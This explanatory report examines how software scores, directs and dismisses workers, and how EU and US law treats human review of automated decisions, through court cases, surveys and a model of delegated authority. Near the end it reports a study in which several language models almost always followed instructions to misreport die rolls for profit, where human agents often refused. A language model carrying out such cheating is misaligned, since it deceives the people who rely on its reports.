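Warehouses offer the clearest example of how a sensor reading can lead to a sanction. Kellogg and colleagues summarize McClelland's 2012 account of a large company that stored and shipped goods for others:

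1. A program on a handheld scanner recorded small details of each worker's conduct, such as arriving late or searching a bin that did not contain the right item.
2. The program calculated a score from these records.
3. Throughout the day, workers and managers could see whether the workers were meeting their targets.
4. If a worker's score was consistently lower than expected, the program alerted a manager to redirect the worker.

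A manager took the last step, but the software had already selected which workers needed correcting. The manager could see a low score more easily than the reason for it. For example, if a colleague had put an item in the wrong bin, the search for it would still go on the record of the worker who had to look for it.

Amazon's tracking of its packers goes further towards punishing them, since bad marks can lead to dismissal. The basic method seems to have changed little between the 2019 report on the system and the workers' accounts from 2024.

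The main change since then is California's new requirement that a human corroborate such dismissals. It does not stop a company from scoring its workers or tying a target to their average speed.

Scoring and direction by handheld device have also spread well beyond warehouses. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues counted how many of their eight practices each worker experienced. Workers averaged about one, but those whose only digital tools were mobile devices averaged 1.6, more than any other group. The researchers suggest that employers are copying the way platforms manage couriers and drivers.

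Workers can also become unable to do their jobs without the software. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system put goods wherever there was space, according to Kellogg and colleagues, so a book might be next to a frying pan. When the system broke down, workers could not find items from memory. A supervisor would presumably have had the same problem, and so could not have taken over from the software.

### Dismissal without review

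The best evidence of software dismissing people comes from online platforms, which generally treat their workers as independent contractors. Kellogg and colleagues report that ride-hailing platforms immediately deactivated drivers who had low passenger ratings and accepted too few rides. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals but never won a project. It also hid the profiles of freelancers who had not worked for 30 days. Some drivers have challenged their removal in court.

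The evidence is much thinner for ordinary employees. The OECD's 14% figure covers firms with software that sanctions poor performance, but doesn't show whether a manager approves each sanction. The 7% of EU workers who said software can cancel their shifts were describing a rule that their employer may rarely apply. Neither survey asked specifically about dismissal. *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes systems that recommend dismissals to a manager, who makes the formal decision.

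It is therefore well established that software instructs and monitors employees, but not that it often dismisses them without review. The practice may be rare, or researchers may have missed it. De Micheli and colleagues found that firms, especially in logistics, were reluctant to discuss their experience with these systems.

Software can also push workers out without dismissing them. If a program gives a part-time cashier fewer shifts each time her rating falls, she may eventually have none left, and a supervisor who reviews only dismissals would have nothing to review. National differences suggest that such systems result from choice or regulation and are not inevitable when employers use computers. In Spain, 16% of workers said they could automatically lose shifts because of a low rating, compared with 1% in Finland, where software allocates tasks to more workers than in Spain.

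### Productivity and consistency

Much of the evidence on productivity comes from companies' own figures and from case studies. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million, as Kellogg and colleagues report. They also cite Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress. Using software, the charity found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that someone needed emergency help. It moved such messages up the queue, and its response time for people at high risk fell from 120 seconds to 39.

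The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* describes case studies of logistics and healthcare in four countries. The studies found simpler work processes and gains in efficiency, but also a strong potential for intrusive surveillance.

Gains depend on workers accepting the software's instructions. At a telecommunications company that Kellogg and colleagues discuss, a program recommended customers for the sales staff to approach. The staff, whose commissions depended on the result, could not see the program's reasons and often disagreed with its choices. They pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them. In Simon's terms, the recommendations fell outside the staff's area of acceptance, and the software had little authority over them until the employer enforced its instructions.

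Software can also apply a rule more consistently than a group of supervisors with different habits and favorites. This is an advantage only if the rule and the data are fair. Kellogg and colleagues point out that customers have discriminated against workers in online labor markets, and that a customer who leaves an unfair rating is not accountable as a manager would be. A program that treats all ratings alike will apply the customers' prejudice consistently.

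### Stress and injury

Eurofound studied three kinds of algorithmic management, and employees under any of them reported higher demands, particularly more intense work. Monitoring was associated with the worst outcomes. Among people whose jobs were already demanding, those monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement. Task allocation was not associated with these differences, and automated scheduling seemed to help people in these jobs slightly.

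Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found much weaker links across the whole workforce. Stress had a correlation of 0.03 with software that directs work and −0.01 with software that evaluates it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But stress was clearly higher among the roughly 2% of workers who faced every type of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. It was also higher among another 7%, many in transport and logistics, who had software tracking their physical movements and directing their work.

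The two studies suggest that close monitoring combined with direction does more harm than a computer-generated roster. Neither can establish the cause, because each compared different workers at one point in time, and employers may monitor jobs that were already stressful. The workplace also matters. A Norwegian survey by Hilde Nagell, summarized by the think tank FEPS, linked algorithmic management to heavier workloads and more stress but found that these effects were not inevitable.

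There is less evidence on injuries. According to Eurofound, employees under algorithmic management report more physical risks, but machine operators, whose work is riskier anyway, are among the workers most exposed to such management. De Micheli and colleagues warn that a faster pace can, in extreme cases, lead to accidents and muscle or joint disorders. They also describe a Swedish transport system that planned pick-ups and drop-offs so tightly that the schedule did not allow for drivers' need for food and toilet breaks. But robots can also take over dangerous tasks. Determining the overall effect on injuries would require injury rates from before and after firms introduced these systems, which the surveys do not provide.

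### What happens to the manager's job

Managers in the OECD survey mostly described their jobs as changing rather than disappearing. Sixty percent said they now needed more analytical skill, such as interpreting data, and only 3% said they needed less. About a third also said they needed more social skill, including empathy and conflict resolution. Milanez and colleagues report that managers often thought the tools had made their own jobs more satisfying.

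Software also manages managers. In the survey by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, managers experienced an average of 0.90 of the eight practices, only slightly below the average for all workers. A shop manager may receive a sales target from one program and use another to pass shifts on to the staff. In that case, much of the manager's authority has moved to the people at headquarters who choose the programs and their settings, and perhaps some to the software.

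The shop manager remains as responsible as before, despite having less control. CEC European Managers argues that managers are still accountable for results and for their staff's wellbeing even when technical systems handle daily control. This is reasonable for a senior manager who can change the system or switch it off, but harder on a supervisor who can do neither.

Just over half of workers under algorithmic management said they had a clear procedure for disputing an automated decision, according to the European Parliament. The others would probably complain first to their supervisor, who may be unable to explain or change the decision.

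## Legal limits on automated decisions about workers

Company law barely restricts employers from letting software manage their staff, but data protection and employment law are stricter. In the European Union, these laws require a human to take part in some decisions, and the main dispute is over how much that person must do. US law mostly regulates the results of such decisions, although California now requires human involvement too.

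### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly every organization that handles personal data in the EU, including employers. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A dismissal easily meets the requirement for a legal or significant effect, while a small change to next week's roster probably does not.

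A company can still make such decisions if a law authorizes them, if they are necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work, since few employees can safely refuse. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), explains that symbolic human involvement does not count under the guidelines. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

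Article 22 clearly applies if nobody reviews the decision to dismiss Dana, the packer. It presumably also applies if the dismissal letter goes out unless her supervisor stops it, at least when he does nothing. It does not apply if the program only advises him. It is harder to say whether it applies if he has to confirm a list of forty names in an afternoon, because he formally makes every decision.

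Dana's fictional warehouse is in Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its limits on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British companies can now make most of these decisions if they provide safeguards such as human review on request. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the question about the forty names remains, but the answer matters less.

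### How the SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 to scores

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A loan applicant who had been turned down by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected this argument. It treated the score itself as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A low SCHUFA score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the agency could say it had not decided anything. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes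 that they also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The judgment concerned loans, but its reasoning fits recruitment well. If an employer almost never interviews applicants whom a supplier's software scores below 60, the score could count as the decision, even if a recruiter signs each rejection.

The ruling less clearly covers an employer that scores its own workers. In SCHUFA's case, the agency knew how the score worked and the bank made the formal decision, so the applicant might have had nobody to hold to account. An employer that both produces the score and makes the decision cannot shift responsibility to another company, so a court might see no gap in legal protection. Still, if Dana's supervisor confirms 39 of every 40 names, it would be odd to give Dana less protection than a loan applicant because her employer produced the score itself.

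The CJEU did not say how often a decision-maker must depart from a score before their reliance on it stops being strong. A frequency test would not distinguish a recruiter who agrees with nearly every score because the scores are good from one who accepts the scores without opening a file.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a human review in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they could sue in Amsterdam because the companies had offices in the Netherlands.

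One case involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software with dozens of rules flagged suspicious behavior, and two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required the team to look at facts beyond the software's findings.

The lower court had accepted this in 2021. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 summary of the ruling, the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. Formally, this is a stronger check than many human managers face when they dismiss someone.

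For three of the four drivers, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) by Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers in court. The risk team worked in Krakow and had not contacted these drivers, and Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the team's members had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account.

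The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The number of people who approved the decision therefore mattered less than evidence that they could have decided differently. An interview is good evidence because it can bring out facts that the software lacks. If Dana's supervisor talks to her for five minutes, he will learn that she was ill. But an interviewer can read questions from a script and ignore the answers, and the court did not require proof that the fourth driver's interview had influenced anyone.

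The outcome also depended on Uber's evidence. Fountain Court (2023), a note by a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, stresses that the court rejected the review "on the facts". Another company with similar reviewers but better records might have won.

### Pay, ride allocation and the right to an explanation

The appeal court also considered decisions that no human at Uber or Ola reviewed. In 2021 the lower court had accepted that Ola's automatic fines and deductions significantly affected drivers, but not that matching drivers with passengers did (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The appeal court went much further and, according to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), counted five processes as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts.

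The court's reasoning on pay could matter in many other jobs. The price of one trip has little effect on a driver's income, but Uber's system sets a price for every passenger, and the court treated these prices as successive decisions that together determine that income. A program that cuts a cashier's shifts a little each week could have the same cumulative effect.

Both companies had to explain how these systems worked. They argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court found a complete refusal disproportionate. Metikoš reports that they had to disclose which factors the systems considered and how much weight each had, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties (Eurofound, 2023).

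However, the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that people have just as much interest in an explanation when a human decides with crucial help from an algorithm, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took the broader view in 2020. Under the narrow reading, a company that adds enough human review to avoid the ban also avoids this duty to explain its software. The interviewed driver lost his request for information as well as his claim about the decision.

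In the continuing Uber litigation, claimants in a class action argue that the company's automated pay-setting and ride allocation are themselves unlawful. Their claims appear on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. If they succeed, Uber would need either a valid exception under Article 22 or human involvement in millions of small decisions, which seems impractical.

### The fine of August 2026

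On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and failing to inform drivers properly. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The regulator found that Uber has since stopped doing this.

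Uber has appealed. It told reporters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by Euronext. The regulator disputes the claim about deactivations in the case of drivers with low ratings.

The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", in the words of *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated in the case. The fine therefore does little to establish how good a human review must be. But it does change platforms' incentives, because a platform that automated suspensions previously risked mostly lawsuits from a few drivers at a time.

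In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority also argued for a stricter standard, under which reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that a company could then automate a decision even if a human could make it. This would make it easier to argue that automation is necessary for a contract, the exception an employer or platform would be most likely to use.

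### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. If a platform controls their work, the directive presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on software also protect people who are truly self-employed.

Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. This rule is simpler than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exception for contracts or consent. Platforms must also assign enough people to monitor their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The directive protects these people from dismissal for doing so. This protection, which the GDPR lacks, matters because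 reviewers have little real authority if they risk their jobs by disagreeing with the system.

A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons and can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Platforms must also tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. They may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

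Reviews of automated deactivations seem to catch many mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, but even half that error rate would be poor for a human manager.

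The directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law before workers can rely on it against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Szabová (2026) reported in August, in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, that most of a fuller Czech bill was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

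Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions also fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labor laws. The Commission can sue late governments, but that usually takes years. Meanwhile, if an app closes a Berlin courier's account, the courier has to rely mainly on Article 22 and German employment law.

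The directive also applies only to platform work. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, but the directive does not cover staff in an ordinary warehouse or shop, even if software schedules, rates and disciplines them in much the same way.

### The AI Act and proposals for a wider law

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" if employers use them to select applicants, to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behavior or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand and override their output, and can stop the systems. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell workers before using such a system.

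These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to December 2, 2027, for employment systems. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Biber notes that the draft act warned the people overseeing AI about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the final text keeps the warning. But Biber argues that human oversight alone cannot make an automated system legitimate. The act also gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. This right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, which partly answers Metikoš's complaint.

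The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The act might therefore not cover a program that dismisses a packer after three flags, though it covers a model that predicts which packers will underperform. The harm to the packer is the same in both cases, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between them.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for all workplaces. It wanted humans to make decisions such as hiring and dismissal. The Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself. The Commission planned to deal with working conditions more broadly in a Quality Jobs Act, scheduled for the end of 2026. Until the EU passes such a law, food couriers will have clearer protection against dismissal by software than packers.

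### Mobley v. Workday

Most US workers are employed "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. They usually can't challenge a dismissal legally just because software made the decision. The main exception is discrimination, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on how discrimination law applies to hiring software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

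Workday argued, much as SCHUFA had, that it only supplied tools and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California let most of the case go ahead. It accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the traditional task of rejecting candidates to it. The judge saw no reason to treat the delegation differently because software did the work, since employers could otherwise avoid discrimination law by automating. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

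These rulings settled who could be sued but left open whether the software had discriminated. Like the SCHUFA judgment, they hold that the supplier of a score can be responsible for what others do with it. But the CJEU considered whether a human had really made the decision, while discrimination law concerns which groups the process rejects. Having a recruiter confirm its choices does not make biased software lawful, even if the recruiter reads every application carefully.

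European courts can use discrimination law in the same way. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike.

### California, Colorado and Illinois

In 2025, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers and required them to give notice of many automated systems. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it was too broad and would have required notice even for innocuous tools.

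Newsom nevertheless accepted the bill's central rule on dismissal in September 2026, when he signed its successor, Senate Bill 947, which requires human corroboration.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules for larger businesses, which must comply from January 1, 2027. If software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant employment decision, the business must tell workers and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Human involvement counts under the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

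Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have to tell people when automated technology materially influences important decisions about them, including those about jobs. They will also have to explain unfavorable results and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The review comes after the decision, so someone who does not ask for it may never have a human look at their case.

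Illinois, like *Mobley*, applies discrimination law to automated decisions. Since January 1, 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must tell workers when they use AI for these purposes, but the law does not require a human to review the decisions.

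### Which tests would a rubber stamp pass?

Suppose Dana's supervisor has completed the training and has full authority to reject the software's recommendations, but he confirms all forty dismissals in ten minutes without opening a file. The table shows the likely result under each rule, assuming the rule applies to his employer and is in effect.

| Rule | What it asks of the human | Would his approval pass? |
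|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real involvement by someone able to change the decision | Probably not, after the Uber ruling |
| Platform Work Directive | A human makes the decision, and the worker gets written reasons | Uncertain |
| AI Act | Competent, trained people with authority oversee the system | Possibly |
| California, Senate Bill 947 | Corroboration with relevant supporting information | No |
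| California privacy rules | Analysis of the output and other relevant information | No, but the employer could still use the software if it met the notice and opt-out rules |
| Colorado | A review on request, where commercially reasonable | Yes, until the worker asks for a review |
| Illinois and federal discrimination law | Nothing | The approval makes no difference |

The AI Act's requirements mostly concern the overseer and the design of the system. An employer could meet much of what they require by choosing a qualified supervisor and giving him a working override button, although a regulator could argue that he must also carry out the oversight. The directive's requirement that a human make the decision is similarly ambiguous. A court might accept a signature as sufficient, or it might follow the Amsterdam court and require evidence of judgment. The duty to give written reasons helps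 only if a person writes them.

California's corroboration rule is the hardest to satisfy with a signature alone, because the supervisor needs some information that supports the dismissal. But he could arguably meet the rule by opening the packing records, seeing the same low numbers that triggered the flag and signing, without learning anything about Dana's illness. An interview like the one that persuaded the Amsterdam court would have been more useful to her, but neither Article 22 nor the California law expressly requires one before a dismissal.

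Workers also have to find out enough to bring a claim. The Uber drivers had a union, a specialist organization and a lawyer, and they still needed an appeal to establish that the reviews were symbolic. A packer who receives a letter with her supervisor's name on it may not know that software chose her.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for each case or limits how many cases one person can review. It would be easy to record how often supervisors overrule the software, but no rule requires a particular rate, and a fixed quota would lead supervisors to reject some sound recommendations to meet it. Regulating workload is more promising. If one supervisor had ten minutes for forty dismissals, an inspector could conclude that the supervisor did not review them, without knowing how accurate the software was.

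## How decisions pass to software without a formal transfer

A supervisor can lose control over dismissals without anyone taking it away. The job description stays the same and the override button still works, but the supervisor has less and less reason to press it. Aghion and Tirole modelled this process for a superior and a human subordinate. If software takes the subordinate's place, their model implies that a sensible manager will check good software less than bad software.

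### The shrinking gain from checking

In the model, a superior and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects, and the superior has the formal right to choose one. Here, the superior is a manager and the subordinate is a program. The manager learns which project suits him best with probability *E*, which rises with his effort. The program finds a project to recommend with probability *e*.

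If the manager knows his best project, he picks it and ignores the program. If he doesn't know but the program has a recommendation, he approves it rather than choose blindly. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and in those cases the program has real authority. If he doesn't know and the program has no recommendation, the company does nothing.

The program's recommendation may differ from what the manager would have chosen. Suppose his own best choice is worth *B* to him and the program's choice is worth, on average, a fraction *a* of that. He can expect *eaB* if he learns nothing and gets *B* if he learns which choice is best, so a successful check gains him (1 − *ea*)*B*. He will put in more effort only while the expected benefit of the extra effort outweighs its burden.

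The table shows the results for weak and strong software. The last two rows assume that checking gets harder at a rate that makes the manager's chance of success equal to 1 − *ea*.

| | Weak software | Strong software |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has a recommendation (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Value of its choice relative to the manager's best (*a*) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gain from checking (1 − *ea*) | 0.70 | 0.145 |
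| Share of decisions the manager makes (*E*) | 70% | 14.5% |
| Share the software makes, (1 − *E*)*e* | 15% | 81% |

The results in the second column are worth about 0.88 of *B* to the manager on average, compared with 0.79 in the first, and take him much less effort, so he is not being careless.

The manager does need to know how good the program is, though. If he believes that *a* is 0.9 and it is really 0.5, the gain from checking is 0.525, more than three times what he thinks, and he would discover this mainly by checking. The model also uses averages, which can hide a rare large loss. If a program matches the manager's best choice 999 times and then makes one decision that loses 99 times what each of those choices gains, it still averages 0.9. A manager who relied on the average would probably approve that decision too.

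Software also lacks one advantage that Aghion and Tirole found in human subordinates, who work harder when their superior interferes less because they are more likely to get their way. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat. But a program does not work harder because its manager is busy, so a company that overloads its managers loses control without gaining initiative.

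An experiment with recruiters supports the model's main prediction. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with help from AI. Compared with recruiters given a worse AI, those given a better one spent less time on the CVs and followed its recommendations more readily. They were also less accurate, which the model does not predict. They seem to have relaxed more than the quality of the software justified.

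### Automation bias

The manager in the model stops checking because it is no longer worth the effort, but automation bias can affect people even while they are checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

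Experience helped, but even the experts misread most of the images when the suggestion was wrong. They could have reached the right answer from the image alone. A supervisor who sees only a name and a score has much less information for checking a suggestion.

Competent reviewers make fewer of these mistakes but still make some, which is a problem for rules that rely on the reviewer's competence, as several European rules do.

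### Too many cases

Aghion and Tirole also model a superior with several subordinates, which increases the effort each additional check takes. If the manager in the table supervised ten of the weak programs instead of one, he would make only 7% of the decisions himself. The programs' share would triple to about 47%, even though they were no better.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

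The software, called PXDX, compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Cost explains why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that an ordinary rejection can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than a proper review of each one would have cost.

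Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment and that its reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company also says only a small subset of services goes through PXDX.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let some of their claims proceed, partly because Cigna's rules call for a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary (Courthouse News reported the ruling). Georgetown Law's docket lists a dismissal order on August 13, 2026, but on August 24 the two sides filed a joint stipulation to extend deadlines, so at least part of the case seems to be continuing.

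People wrote the list, and they probably held most of the real authority over these claims. Cigna's doctors were not misled by clever software. The case matters because the company kept a doctor's signature on every rejection for more than a decade after the signature had stopped meaning that a doctor had reviewed the claim.

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025). He also doubts that more time would solve the problem. Many of these systems make statistical predictions, which people are not very good at making. Green therefore sees little reason to expect people to be good at evaluating the software's predictions.

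After surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Green argued that people seem unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Yet human oversight is quickly becoming US policymakers' default answer to AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

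Green's argument about prediction is strongest when the reviewer and the software have the same information. Dana's supervisor may be worse than the program at predicting who will miss next month's target, but he can find out that she was ill. He would still need time to talk to her.

### What the manager never sees

The model assumes that managers can investigate their options themselves. But in many companies, managers learn about their options from the program they are supposed to check, as when a recruiter sees only the software's shortlist.

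Software can also leave out facts about the cases it does show. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate whose goals differ a lot from the superior's does better by withholding information that would make checking easier. A program can also make checking harder, without any such motive, if its screen has room for a score and a button but not for the worker's own account. The designer may have wanted a tidy screen and never thought about authority.

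### The price of overriding

In another version of the model, the subordinate can act without approval, and the superior can reverse the decision afterwards, but only with some effort. The superior therefore reverses a decision only when it matters enough to justify that effort. Suppose that to keep Dana, her supervisor must do an hour of paperwork and explain himself to the site manager. He will probably do it for a packer he cannot spare, but let most of the software's other choices stand, including some he believes are wrong.

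Employers can discourage workers from overriding software without mentioning overrides. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Opening files would have slowed the doctors down, so Cigna did not need a rule against it.

The risk of blame probably also encourages the supervisor to follow the system. If he confirms a dismissal that turns out to be unfair, he can say that he followed the system, but if he keeps a packer who goes on missing her targets, he alone is responsible for that decision.

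### Lost skill and dependence on a supplier

People who rely on software may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Some of the best evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous (Budzyń et al., 2025). In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

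The study followed the doctors for only a few months and was not a randomized experiment, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, it weakens human review just when the company comes to depend on that review. In the model's terms, the manager has to work harder for the same *E*, so he checks even less.

A company that has lost the skill also finds it harder to leave its supplier. The supplier may update the model and change how its customers rank applicants or choose vendors, without anyone at those companies deciding to change anything. If managers don't test each update, some of the real authority over their decisions lies outside the firm.

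### Setting the goal and leaving the method open

A manager can also give up control willingly, by giving software a goal without specifying how to reach it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people delegate in this way to avoid responsibility for cheating. Participants observed ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overreporting.

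In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine. The proportion who were honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing an explicit rule for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
| By turning a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

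A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same proportions among those who did. The researchers argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without spelling it out. Some of the drop may have occurred because the dial had seven settings, and a participant could leave it somewhere in the middle without thinking of that as cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls.

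In a later study, participants gave written instructions to human agents or language models. They did not ask the models for more cheating than they asked of humans. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though the researchers paid them to comply.

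In Simon's terms, cheating fell outside the area of acceptance of many human agents, while most of the models had almost no such limit. A human subordinate may refuse a manager's improper order, which protects the company as well as the public. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each user's instructions reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat more than any other warning, but such a ban works only if somebody has foreseen the particular kind of cheating.

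The sums were tiny and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about people should remain valid for longer. They suggest that some managers who don't check how the software reached its target would rather not know, a motive that Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out.

### When people reject good advice

People do not always defer to software. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones, for example of business students' performance. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. After seeing both make mistakes, they lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human.

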